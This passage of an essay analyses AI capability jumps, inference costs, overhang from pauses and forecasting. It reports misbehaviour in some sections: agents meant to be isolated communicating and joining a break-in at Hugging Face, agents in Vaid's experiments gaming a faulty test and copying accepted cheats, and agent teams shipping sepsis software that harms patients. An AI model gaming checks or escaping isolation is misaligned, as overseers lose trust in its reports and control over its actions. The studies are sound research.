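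Wei and colleagues also saw that scoring might play a part. On six tasks where small models scored at about chance level, the probability they gave to the right answer was already rising with size. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this the main explanation. Suppose a right answer has *L* tokens, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent. If the scoring rule accepts only perfect answers, the model's score is

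*p*<sup>*L*</sup>.

For a five-token answer, raising *p* from 50% to 70% and then 90% takes the score from 3% to 17% and then 59%.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden improvements depend on how performance is measured, using GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of perfect answers, the improvement became smooth. When they used more test questions, even the small models did slightly better than chance at giving perfect answers. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model rates the right option as the most likely.

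*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) points out that a smooth measure can mislead too. Schaeffer and colleagues had rescored some multiple-choice tests with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. On four-option questions whose right answers are evenly spread among the options, a model that always gives the first option 100% averages 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. The second model seems much better, although neither has learned anything about the questions.

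Work since 2025 supports part of each side's case. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on multi-step problems. Scores stayed near zero until models had about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training, then rose sharply. But a trend fitted to the weaker models correctly predicted how the stronger ones would do on every step except the last, which was a simple division. The prediction probably failed there because errors had accumulated over the earlier steps, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect.

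Other jumps remain whichever measure researchers use. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of random starting points and tested whether they could add longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, those that had learned to do this and those that hadn't, and the clusters remained under a continuous measure of error. The share of models that succeeded mostly rose gradually with size. A researcher who trains only one model of each size can therefore see a jump that depends partly on the random starting points.

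Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar randomness in when a model acquires a skill. They studied ten training runs at each of five model sizes. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared at a different point in each run, and some of the smaller models never acquired it. When the ability appeared, the probability of the correct token rose sharply between one saved version of the model and the next. The model had just learned which earlier tokens to attend to, and copying those attention patterns into the previous version gave that version most of the skill.

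*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of measure explains some emergent abilities but not all. It is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model. The claim that emergent abilities are a mirage was therefore too broad, although it still explains apparent jumps well when long answers are given all-or-nothing scores.

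Jumps in capability that still appear under a different measure come from training. Cheaper hardware for running a finished model can't cause them, because it doesn't change the model's weights. It can only cause a sudden rise in an all-or-nothing score while the model's underlying performance improves smoothly.

### Tasks in which every step must succeed

Partial credit is useful to researchers, but a customer may have no use for a partly finished job. If an agent moves a company's records to a new system in 500 steps and one step corrupts the data, the other 499 may be worthless. In such cases the formula for exact answers describes a real threshold, where *p* is now the reliability of each step and *L* is the number of steps.

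| Reliability per step | Success over 50 steps | 500 steps | 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 0.7% | almost 0% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% removes nine errors in ten. How sudden the change looks depends on how fast the error rate falls. If developers start at 99% and halve the error rate every year, success on the 500-step task rises from 0.7% to 8% after one year, 29% after two and 53% after three. If they halve it every two months, the same rise takes six months.

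Most real work tolerates mistakes better than this, because an agent can often notice a mistake and fix it. Errors also tend to cluster, since an agent that misunderstands a job may get many steps wrong for the same reason.

Cheaper hardware can raise reliability if the operator spends the savings on checks. Suppose an agent gets 1% of steps wrong, and a second copy of the model reviews each step, accepting every correct one and catching 90% of the errors. If the agent redoes whatever the reviewer rejects, the error rate falls to about 0.1%, and the chance of completing 500 steps without an error rises from 0.7% to 60%. This roughly doubles the cost if a review costs as much as a step. Repeating the whole task 100 times without review would cost 100 times as much and produce at least one success only 48% of the time.

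With a fixed budget, halving the cost of inference could turn a nearly useless agent into one that usually succeeds. The cost would halve in about two years and eight months at the 30% yearly improvement in chips' cost-effectiveness, or in ten months at the 2.3-fold yearly rate measured on agent tasks. A customer willing to pay double could have had the same reliability from the start.

All this depends on the reviewer catching errors that the agent misses. Two copies of one model may miss the same errors, in which case a second review takes more compute but adds little reliability.

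### Thresholds in price and speed

A model that costs less per hour than a person may still be more expensive per finished job, because the employer also pays for failed attempts and for checking. If an attempt costs *c* in tokens and *h* in human checking, and succeeds with probability *q*, the average cost of a success is

(*c* + *h*) / *q*.

Suppose a job costs $40 when a person does it. An AI attempt costs $12 in tokens, a person spends $10 worth of time checking it, and one attempt in four succeeds. Each success costs $88 on average, so nobody uses the AI. Even if tokens were free, each success would still cost $40, the same as having a person do the job. If 60% of attempts succeeded, the cost would fall to about $37 at the original token price, and use could jump.

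Hardware matters more when checking is automatic. If a program can check the work for free, each success costs $48, and cutting token prices by a fifth lowers that to just below $40. A modest price cut could therefore cause a surge in the use of AI for programming while hardly affecting its use for work that people have to review.

Behaviour can also change abruptly when a model's speed crosses a threshold, and several experiments isolate the effect of speed. *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 100 tasks that keep changing while the model thinks. It slowed down the tasks while leaving the model the same, which is much like running the model on a faster chip.

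| Speed of the tasks | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Normal | 9% |
| 4 times slower | 17% |
| 16 times slower | 48% |
| 64 times slower | 57% |
| Paused until the model acts | 75% |

This is the strongest evidence that faster hardware alone can change what a fixed model accomplishes. The pass rate rises most steeply between speedups of 4 and 16 times, where it gains 31 points. Jalapeño's top speed was about three to four times that of the Blackwell racks in OpenAI's tests, which would add about eight points by this measure. The speedup over ordinary service is larger. Many models now write 35 tokens a second for customers, while Jalapeño reached about 700 on large open models, which is 20 times as fast. If Astra sped up that much, and its other delays shrank in proportion, it might pass about half of these tasks instead of a tenth.

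More reasoning is a poor substitute for speed here. At normal speed, Astra passed 8% of the tasks at low reasoning effort and 9% at extra-high effort, because the extra thinking used up the time it was meant to save. On *Gaia2* (2026), a test of AI assistants, longer thinking improved models' results on ordinary tasks but worsened them on timed ones. *ARE* (2025) compares models at their real speed with the same models when every action takes exactly one second, and finds that speed significantly affects results on timed tasks.

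A model that seems to lack a skill may have it but respond too slowly to use it. In *The World Won't Wait* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds to respond, yet it beat a faster model called Jev in five of six types of computer game when the games paused for each response. Live games continue while the model responds. In one round of Snake, the snake moved before a command to turn took effect, and the late turn was fatal. But faster responses don't fix bad decisions, and the fast models in these tests also played poorly.

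A system either meets a task's deadline or misses it, but its average pass rate rises more gradually as hardware gets faster, because different tasks have different deadlines. A sudden change is more likely in a market where most customers want about the same speed. Callers to a telephone service, for example, expect a reply within a second or two, so an agent that cuts its delay from five seconds to one could go from unusable to popular without any change to its weights.

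### Behaviour that appears in groups

In July 2026, according to METR, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated during a security test, and many took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Controlled experiments have since examined how agents affect one another.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on cheating with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions told agents not to write code specially to pass the test and to report a task they couldn't complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated.

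In teams, the agents could read a record of their teammates' programs, each labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of these experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, but some other models also cheated more after one accepted cheat. GPT-4.1's rate of cheating rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

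Rejecting the cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated. An "accepted" label in the record probably acted as permission, but the record also showed agents a method that worked.

Vaid then built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while other agents did so 2% of the time. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule.

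Teams can also fail because each agent leaves a problem to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was required to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to meet both requirements.

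The teams' software usually missed more cases than a single agent's. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about one point for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models tested, at three points. A more capable model therefore doesn't reliably make a team safer or more dangerous.

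Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix it if they did. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and give one programmer authority to fix any part of the system.

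Agents that serve different people face a further problem, because their users compete for the same resources. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving everybody with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In its 77 scenarios, users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for releasing software.

With the shared computing budget, a single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, while separate agents that could message one another achieved 30%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%. As the teams of separate Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to 16, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. The larger teams faced different scenarios, though, so size may not explain the whole drop.

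Better organisation often helped teams catch up with a single agent. In the clinic, clearer instructions about booking raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for a single agent without those instructions.

### Whether more copies are enough

Cheap inference makes large groups of agents affordable, but none of the studies by Vaid, Srinivasan and Paliskara varied the price or speed of inference, so they provide no direct evidence of what cheaper hardware would do. They mostly varied what the agents saw, what they had to do, or how they were organised.

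When Vaid changed only the size of a team, it barely affected how often agents cheated. With nothing in the shared record, none of 155 agents cheated in teams of seven, and two of 159 cheated in teams of 256. Agents also copied cheating without a group. When the record presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents repeated it.

The number of agents could still affect how outbreaks of cheating begin. If each agent has a 1% chance of cheating unprompted, the chance of at least one cheater is 7% in a team of seven and 92% in a team of 256. If the software accepts the first cheat and every agent can see it, most of the team may start cheating too. The risk rises steadily with each added agent, but an operator who expands from seven agents to 256 all at once would see a sudden change.

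The best evidence that size alone can change a group's behaviour comes from a simpler setting. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) simulated a game in which randomly chosen pairs of agents each pick one of two words and score points if they match. Larger groups settled on the same word more consistently, and above a certain size they almost always did. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. For one pair of words, a single agent running Meta's Llama favoured the first, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the second.

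Running six agents together costs little, so operators may already have crossed many thresholds of this kind. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that groups of 20 and 500 agents followed majority opinion in much the same way, though the larger groups conformed slightly more in some cases. It is unclear whether either result would carry over to agents doing long, complicated work.

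Copies of one model can also interfere with each other because they think alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents sharing a resource that could complete eight jobs. Groups running OpenAI's Sol completed 6.00 jobs on average. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent also received a different number, but fell to 5.12 when all nine received the same number. Adding identical copies may therefore achieve little until the operator gives them a way to make different choices.

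Testing large groups of agents is expensive. Running 74 of the *Worse Together* scenarios once with teams of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens, and Paliskara and colleagues say most researchers can't yet afford such experiments. Cheaper inference would let researchers study much larger groups, but companies could deploy groups of that size just as soon.

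## Whether a pause in AI development would store up a jump

A common argument against pausing AI development relies on the stored-up kind of overhang. If governments banned the training of more capable models for five years while chips kept improving, the first training runs after the ban could be far larger than the last ones before it. Capability would then jump instead of rising steadily, and safety researchers who had spent five years studying old models would have little time to study much stronger ones.

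### Altman's case for moving early

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the idea to argue for building AGI soon. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), he wrote that it would be safest for AGI to arrive early and take off slowly. He thought an early arrival made a slow takeoff more likely, partly "due to less of a compute overhang", and that a slow takeoff would give people more time to learn from experience how to make AI safe. He also wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

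The argument works only if hurrying doesn't add to the world's hardware. Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* objects that Altman's plans for more chips would enlarge the overhang he wanted to avoid. Its author later added, in a comment on the LessWrong copy, that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* supports the objection with a simple model of how quickly developers use up different kinds of surplus. In the model, an early takeoff can be softer, but investing more to bring it forward probably makes it faster. By September 2026 Altman had publicly agreed with Dario Amodei's call for the industry to slow down, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026).

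A better version of the argument, which doesn't depend on haste, is that researchers learn most about safety from highly capable systems. The time they have with such systems therefore matters more than the total time before those systems arrive. An early pause adds years when models are too weak for researchers to learn much from them, and the stored-up hardware then shortens the later period, when gradual progress would be most useful. This argument was stronger in 2023 than it is in late 2026, when researchers already have very capable models to study.

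*Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that if superintelligence would otherwise have arrived during a pause, the pause still delays it. If it would have arrived in year three, a five-year pause delays it by at least two years, even if AI catches up completely on the day the pause ends. The benefit is smaller if superintelligence is a long way off. The essay also gives reasons to doubt that AI would catch up quickly or fully, since progress needs algorithms and supporting infrastructure as well as chips.

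### How large the jump could be

If the computing power that a dollar buys grows by a factor *g* each year, a fixed budget buys *g*<sup>*t*</sup> times as much after a pause of *t* years. At 1.4 times a year, it buys 1.4<sup>5</sup>, or about 5.4, times as much after a five-year pause. If the world's total AI computing capacity kept growing 3.4-fold a year, developers would have 3.4<sup>5</sup>, or about 450, times as much after the same pause. By comparison, the roughly 1,000-fold increase in computing power from GPT-3 to GPT-4.5 took four years.

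Higher spending accounts for most of the difference between 5.4-fold and 450-fold growth over five years. If chips improve 1.4-fold a year and capacity grows 3.4-fold, buyers must spend about 2.4 times as much each year. Five more years of that growth would raise annual spending from nearly $1 trillion in 2026 to about $84 trillion, which is most of what the world produces in a year, so capacity could not grow 450-fold in five years even without a pause. Epoch AI also expects each tenfold increase in scale to add about a year to construction time. By its estimate, that would delay a trillion-dollar OpenAI cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

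The larger figure also assumes that chip buyers keep raising their spending even when they have no new models to run. The table shows what happens if they don't. If capacity has been growing 3.4-fold a year, about 71% of it is less than a year old when the pause starts. The calculation starts from that rate of buying and assumes that each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing as it did the year before and that no chips wear out.

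| Yearly spending during the pause | Capacity after five years | Equivalent growth at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rises 2.4-fold every year | about 450 times | 5 years |
| Rises 20% every year | 23 times | 2.5 years |
| Stays level | 12 times | 2 years |
| Falls by half at once | 6.4 times | 1.5 years |
| Falls by three quarters at once | 3.7 times | 1.1 years |
| Stops | no change | none |

If spending stayed level, developers would get two years' growth in computing power at once and still be three years behind where they would have been. This outcome falls between two simple models in *Cruxes for overhang*. In one, developers return to the old curve as soon as the pause ends. In the other, they resume at the old rate and stay behind by the length of the pause. AI Impacts expects the actual outcome to be somewhere between the two. Similarly, a leading company that pauses alone gives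 up its lead only if it can't catch up afterwards.

Spending on AI hardware may fall during a pause rather than stay level. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on AI infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. Investors presumably accept that gap because they expect better models, and a pause would remove that reason. But a pause would also save companies money on research, which they could spend on computing capacity. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, notes that companies must now pay for repeated research cycles while also building capacity for fast-growing demand.

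A 12-fold jump in computing might not produce an equally large jump in training, because text may run short. The amount of text needed grows with the square root of the computation. On Vladimir Nesov's figures, a training run 12 times larger than the largest possible in 2026 would need nearly six times as much text as Common Crawl held.

Much less capacity would build up during a short pause. The open letter that thousands of people signed in 2023 asked for a six-month pause. Even at 3.4-fold a year, capacity would grow only 1.8-fold in that time.

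### Bans and recoveries in other technologies

Jeffrey Heninger looked for the same pattern in other technologies in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) and summarized his answer as "No". He went through the 135 entries of the Performance Curve Database, which mostly track the cost and output of technologies, and the 21 case studies in AI Impacts' study of discontinuities. He looked for graphs with a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. When he found one, he checked whether something outside the technology had caused the pause and whether better inputs explained the recovery. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalized.

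The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, but engineers kept improving aircraft engines. Private buyers could not easily get jet engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and the record rose very fast for two years but did not quite reach the old trend line. Heninger adds that the record had little economic value, and that somebody might have built a jet car sooner if it had mattered more.

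Fibre-optic cables fit the expected graph better, but the pause had a technical cause, because moving from the third generation to the fourth took three simultaneous design changes. Alcohol producers in the United States probably had better industrial methods available when Prohibition ended in 1933, yet Americans drank less afterwards than they had before it began. Even supporters of nuclear power don't expect an overhang. They hope lighter regulation would make reactors ten times cheaper, whereas the cost trend of the 1960s, if extended to the present, would make them about a million times cheaper.

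In the comments on the LessWrong copy of Heninger's article, a reader proposed navies between the world wars as a counterexample. Heninger checked the tonnage of many countries' fleets and found what looked like an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. A navy can also grow quickly because a government spends far more on it, rather than because an input has become better or cheaper.

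The search covered hundreds of graphs but few bans that governments imposed and then lifted completely. It is therefore good evidence that bans rarely end completely, but weaker evidence about what would happen if one did. Heninger still considers an overhang plausible, but not the most likely result of a pause.

One reply is that computing, unlike most inputs, would keep getting cheaper for other reasons. People would still buy phones and games, and companies would still use chips to recommend videos. The jet engine is a good precedent, since airlines and air forces paid for its development and racing drivers made up almost none of the market. But Heninger points out that AI is a major market for GPUs and the only market for Google's TPU chips, so restricting AI should slow progress in chips too. His argument has since grown stronger, with AI forecast to take 69% of the world's DRAM in 2027.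 Other buyers would keep some progress going, but they seem unlikely to pay for anything like the recent growth.

### What a ban leaves running

If a ban covered only training, AI could still supply much of the missing demand for chips. Companies would keep selling access to existing models and would want better chips to run them. If the number of tokens that a given sum buys grew 1.4-fold a year, it would be 5.4 times as large after five years. AISI's security tests suggest that using that many more tokens would make a fixed model's time horizon about three times as long. At the recent pace, new models achieved the same increase in a little over seven months.

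A ban on training would therefore let AI spread widely while its abilities improved slowly. It would also keep chip buyers in business, so it is the kind of pause most likely to build up a large stock of hardware. Some of that stock might be of little use for training, because buyers would probably favour chips made to run large models if nobody could train them, such as Jalapeño or even Taalas's single-model chips.

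A ban that also limited chip production would store up little hardware, although governments would have to monitor chip factories as well as AI companies. A ban on deployment would cut off the income that pays for new chips, but it would leave existing chips idle, and developers could use them all for training as soon as the ban ended.

How the ban ends matters at least as much as what it covers. A government could raise a ceiling on training step by step instead of removing it all at once. If the ceiling rose by at most 3.4-fold a year, developers would need about two years to use up a 12-fold surplus, and longer if the supply of chips kept growing. There is some precedent for a gradual exit. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to all experiments with recombinant DNA. A conference at Asilomar replaced the halt with strict guidelines the next year, and Heninger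 notes that the rules are still tighter than before the halt.

### Better methods and smaller developers

A cap on the size of training runs would still let researchers improve their methods on small models. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations behind the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much computation was used to develop them. A cap equal to the computation used to train GPT-2, or a cap of eight H100 chips, would still have allowed about half of them. The inventors of the Transformer, the design behind most language models, used about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP for all their published experiments. A single H100 running at 40% of its top speed could repeat those experiments in about 28 hours.

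These figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and anything companies kept secret, but researchers with less computing would probably use it more carefully. The computing needed for experiments is also growing. Barnett projects that a typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, so caps at that level might slow progress more than they would have in the past.

Improved methods could add more to the stored-up jump than better chips. Barnett cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year, or 243-fold over five years. If a cap halved that pace on a logarithmic scale, the five-year gain would still be about 16-fold, compared with 5.4-fold from cheaper hardware. Together they would cut the cost of training a given model 84-fold. Some methods that work in small models will fail in large ones, so developers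 might not get all of this gain at once.

By the same calculation, a pause could let more developers build dangerous systems. The computing to train a model as good as GPT-4.5 would cost about $4 million instead of roughly $330 million, an 84-fold fall, so many more companies and governments could afford it. Barnett warns that states may then be unable to monitor all the chips that matter. A fixed ceiling on FLOP would also get weaker every year. If methods kept improving threefold a year, regulators would have to cut the ceiling by two thirds each year to hold capability constant.

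### Limits proposed in late 2026

Most proposals before the US Congress and the AI companies would slow development rather than stop it. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, introduces the SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican are drafting. The act would give the government emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would also let CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI, require "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs used to develop frontier models.

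A limit on how fast capabilities grow would largely avoid the overhang problem while it lasted. Developers might accumulate spare chips and better methods, but they could not use them faster than the limit allowed. If Congress repealed the limit or a court struck it down, capabilities could jump as developers put those chips and methods to use. Limits on inputs, such as training compute, are easier to check, but capabilities could more easily grow faster than expected under them. If training compute could only double each year but methods still improved threefold, effective compute would grow sixfold.

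Hashim and colleagues think the draft's biggest problem is the delay before the rules apply. The emergency power would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. If the world's AI capacity grew 3.4-fold a year, it would be about six times as large by the time the limits began.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping research on more capable models at 15% of a company's computing power and moving the rest to customers and safety work, with outside auditors checking the figures. In their example, a company starts with 64% of its computing power on such research, so the cap cuts its research computing by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total computing power grows 3.4-fold a year, its research computing returns to the old level after about 14 months, which fits their estimate that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion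 by roughly a year. But the company could move the chips back within days of the cap ending, increasing its research computing 4.3-fold without buying anything. Larsen and Dean want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

Anthropic has promised much less. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement so that work on safety could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* appeared in November. According to Parekh's summary, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it is delaying its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Waiting to use a model doesn't store up hardware, and world capacity grows only about 15% in six weeks, so neither of Anthropic's delays risks a noticeable jump. They also give safety work little extra time,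 and Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days inadequate.

Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China. If the talks failed, Lifland would restart development as slowly as possible without losing to China. A slow restart would be hardest then, because a government that believes it is in a race has good reason to use all its stored-up chips and methods at once.

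## How to forecast progress when running costs are falling

A government that limits the pace of AI, or decides when to lift a ban, needs some idea of what models will soon be able to do. Falling costs make this easier to predict. If a job costs $100,000 in tokens today and will cost $1,000 in a few years, anyone who can spend $100,000 now can find out what ordinary users will be able to do then.

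### The HAWK attack as a preview

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a new attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard, and experts had reviewed it for two years without finding this weakness. A group of Mythos agents found it in about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from a researcher who did not specialise in this kind of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. The search cost about $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges developers.

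If the cost falls by a factor *f* each year, the same work costs $100,000/*f*<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* years.

| Yearly fall in cost | Cost in July 2028 | When the cost reaches $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (computation per dollar of chip) | about $59,000 | early 2044 |
| 2.3-fold (chips' performance on agent tasks) | about $19,000 | early 2032 |
| 3-fold | about $11,000 | autumn 2030 |
| 10-fold | $1,000 | July 2028 |
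| 13-fold (price of a given benchmark score) | about $590 | May 2028 |

The first two rows give the cost of running Mythos itself on better chips, while the last also counts the savings from switching to newer models. If $1,000 attacks of this kind arrive in 2028, better chips will account for only a small part of the drop in cost. The tenfold rate is an assumption, because nobody has measured how fast the price of cryptographic research falls. A threefold rate would delay the $1,000 attack by more than two years.

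A published success can also make the work look cheaper than it is, because it leaves out the cost of failed searches. Suppose a model examines methods at $100,000 each and finds a serious weakness in only one of every four. A discovery then costs $400,000 on average, and at the tenfold rate its cost falls to $1,000 about seven months later than the table shows. In Anthropic's further searches, Mythos broke weakened versions of two ciphers in practical time but only slightly improved on attacks against three other methods.

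People's time may not get cheaper either. For roughly another $100,000, Mythos found a way to make the best attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, 200 to 800 times faster. The model took a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the attack was correct. The HAWK attack is a better guide to what will become cheap, because a program can check it by running it and seeing whether it recovers the key.

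### What a small budget hides

Mythos wrote about a billion tokens during the AES work and needed several hundred million to reach its main idea. A tester with $1,000 could have paid for only about 10 million tokens and would probably have found nothing. If the tester repeated this test every July while the cost per token fell tenfold a year, the model would fail in 2026 and 2027 and succeed in 2028. The results would look like a sudden new ability, although the cost had fallen steadily. A tester with $100,000 would have seen the ability in 2026.

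More generally, if a tester spends *B* on a task and ordinary users will spend *b*, the test gives

*w* = ln(*B*/*b*) / ln(*f*) years of warning.

A test at 100 times the ordinary budget gives just over four years' warning if costs fall threefold a year, and two years' warning if they fall tenfold a year. To get two years' warning, a tester needs nine times the ordinary budget if costs fall threefold a year, and 169 times if they fall 13-fold. Testing with small budgets can also hide how fast models are improving, as AISI found in its security tests.

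Spending more doesn't help if the model gives up. In its first AES runs, Mythos concluded that there was "nothing easy to find" and that the researcher should choose another target. It made progress after the researcher told it that models tend to think the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting. A tester who accepted the first answer would have reported that the model lacked the ability.

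The companies that build the models can run the largest tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a loose guess by the forecaster Peter Wildeford that these companies use their models with about 10,000 times as much compute as the public. If costs fall tenfold each year, that would give them four years' warning. Outsiders get that warning only if the companies publish what they find, as Anthropic did with HAWK.

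### What an expensive test can miss

Spending more money buys more tokens but does little to speed up a single agent. To write a billion tokens in a week, the AES project needed the equivalent of about 47 agents, each writing 35 tokens a second continuously. A single agent would need almost 11 months at that speed, and 16 days even at the 700 tokens a second that OpenAI's Jalapeño chip reached on large open models. Nobody can yet test what one agent would find in a billion tokens of reasoning completed within a day. Testers can partly preview the effect of faster chips by slowing down a simulated task, but they can't slow down a financial market or a human opponent.

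Very large groups of agents are a separate problem, because they are expensive to test and smaller tests may not show how they behave. The main idea for the HAWK attack came from two agents exchanging messages. One had rejected the idea too early, and the other found out how to use it. A test with a few dozen agents may show this kind of useful cooperation but miss what happens among a million. At the AES project's prices of about $2,100 per agent per week, a week-long test with a million agents would cost about $2.1 billion. Testers can try groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 and extend the trend, but they would miss a change that begins only in larger groups.

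Developers can't test a model that nobody can train yet, whatever their budget. They have to extrapolate from smaller models, and earlier forecasts of this kind predicted average error more accurately than specific abilities.

### How formal forecasts treat hardware

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) was the most detailed early attempt to build hardware into a forecast. Its model centers on effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. The user estimates how much effective compute it would take to train an AI that could do all the cognitive work people do, and how much less would be enough for a fifth of that work, weighted by economic value. Other inputs set how fast chips and methods improve, how fast spending grows, and how much AI speeds these up as it takes over research.

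Davidson's best guess was that full automation would need about 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP with 2020 methods, and 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating a fifth of the work. He gave even odds that AI would cross that gap in less than three years and a 25% chance that it would take less than one. If the only change were chips improving 1.4-fold a year, a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute would take 27 years. If computing capacity grows 3.4-fold and methods improve threefold each year, it takes about four years, and AI-assisted research could shorten that further. Davidson's short takeoffs therefore depended mostly on spending, better methods and feedback from AI.

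Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a simpler set of equations to forecast METR's time horizon, which uses a 50% success rate where AISI's used 80%. They wrote the horizon *Y* as a function of effective compute,

*Y* = *F*(*AC*),

where *C* is training compute and *A* is the efficiency of the methods. They assumed that methods improve through experiments, at the rate

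d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*<sup>1−*β*</sup>*E*<sup>*λ*</sup>,

where *E* is the compute used for experiments, *λ* measures how much extra experiments help, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. After a while, the efficiency of methods grows *λ*/*β* times as fast as experimental compute.

Between 2019 and 2025, both time horizons and compute grew at steady exponential rates. Whitfill and colleagues showed that, under their assumptions, this makes *F* a power law, and therefore

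growth rate of *Y* = *γ*(1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth rate of research compute.

Here *γ* is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises 1% and the methods stay the same. Research compute covers both training and experiments.

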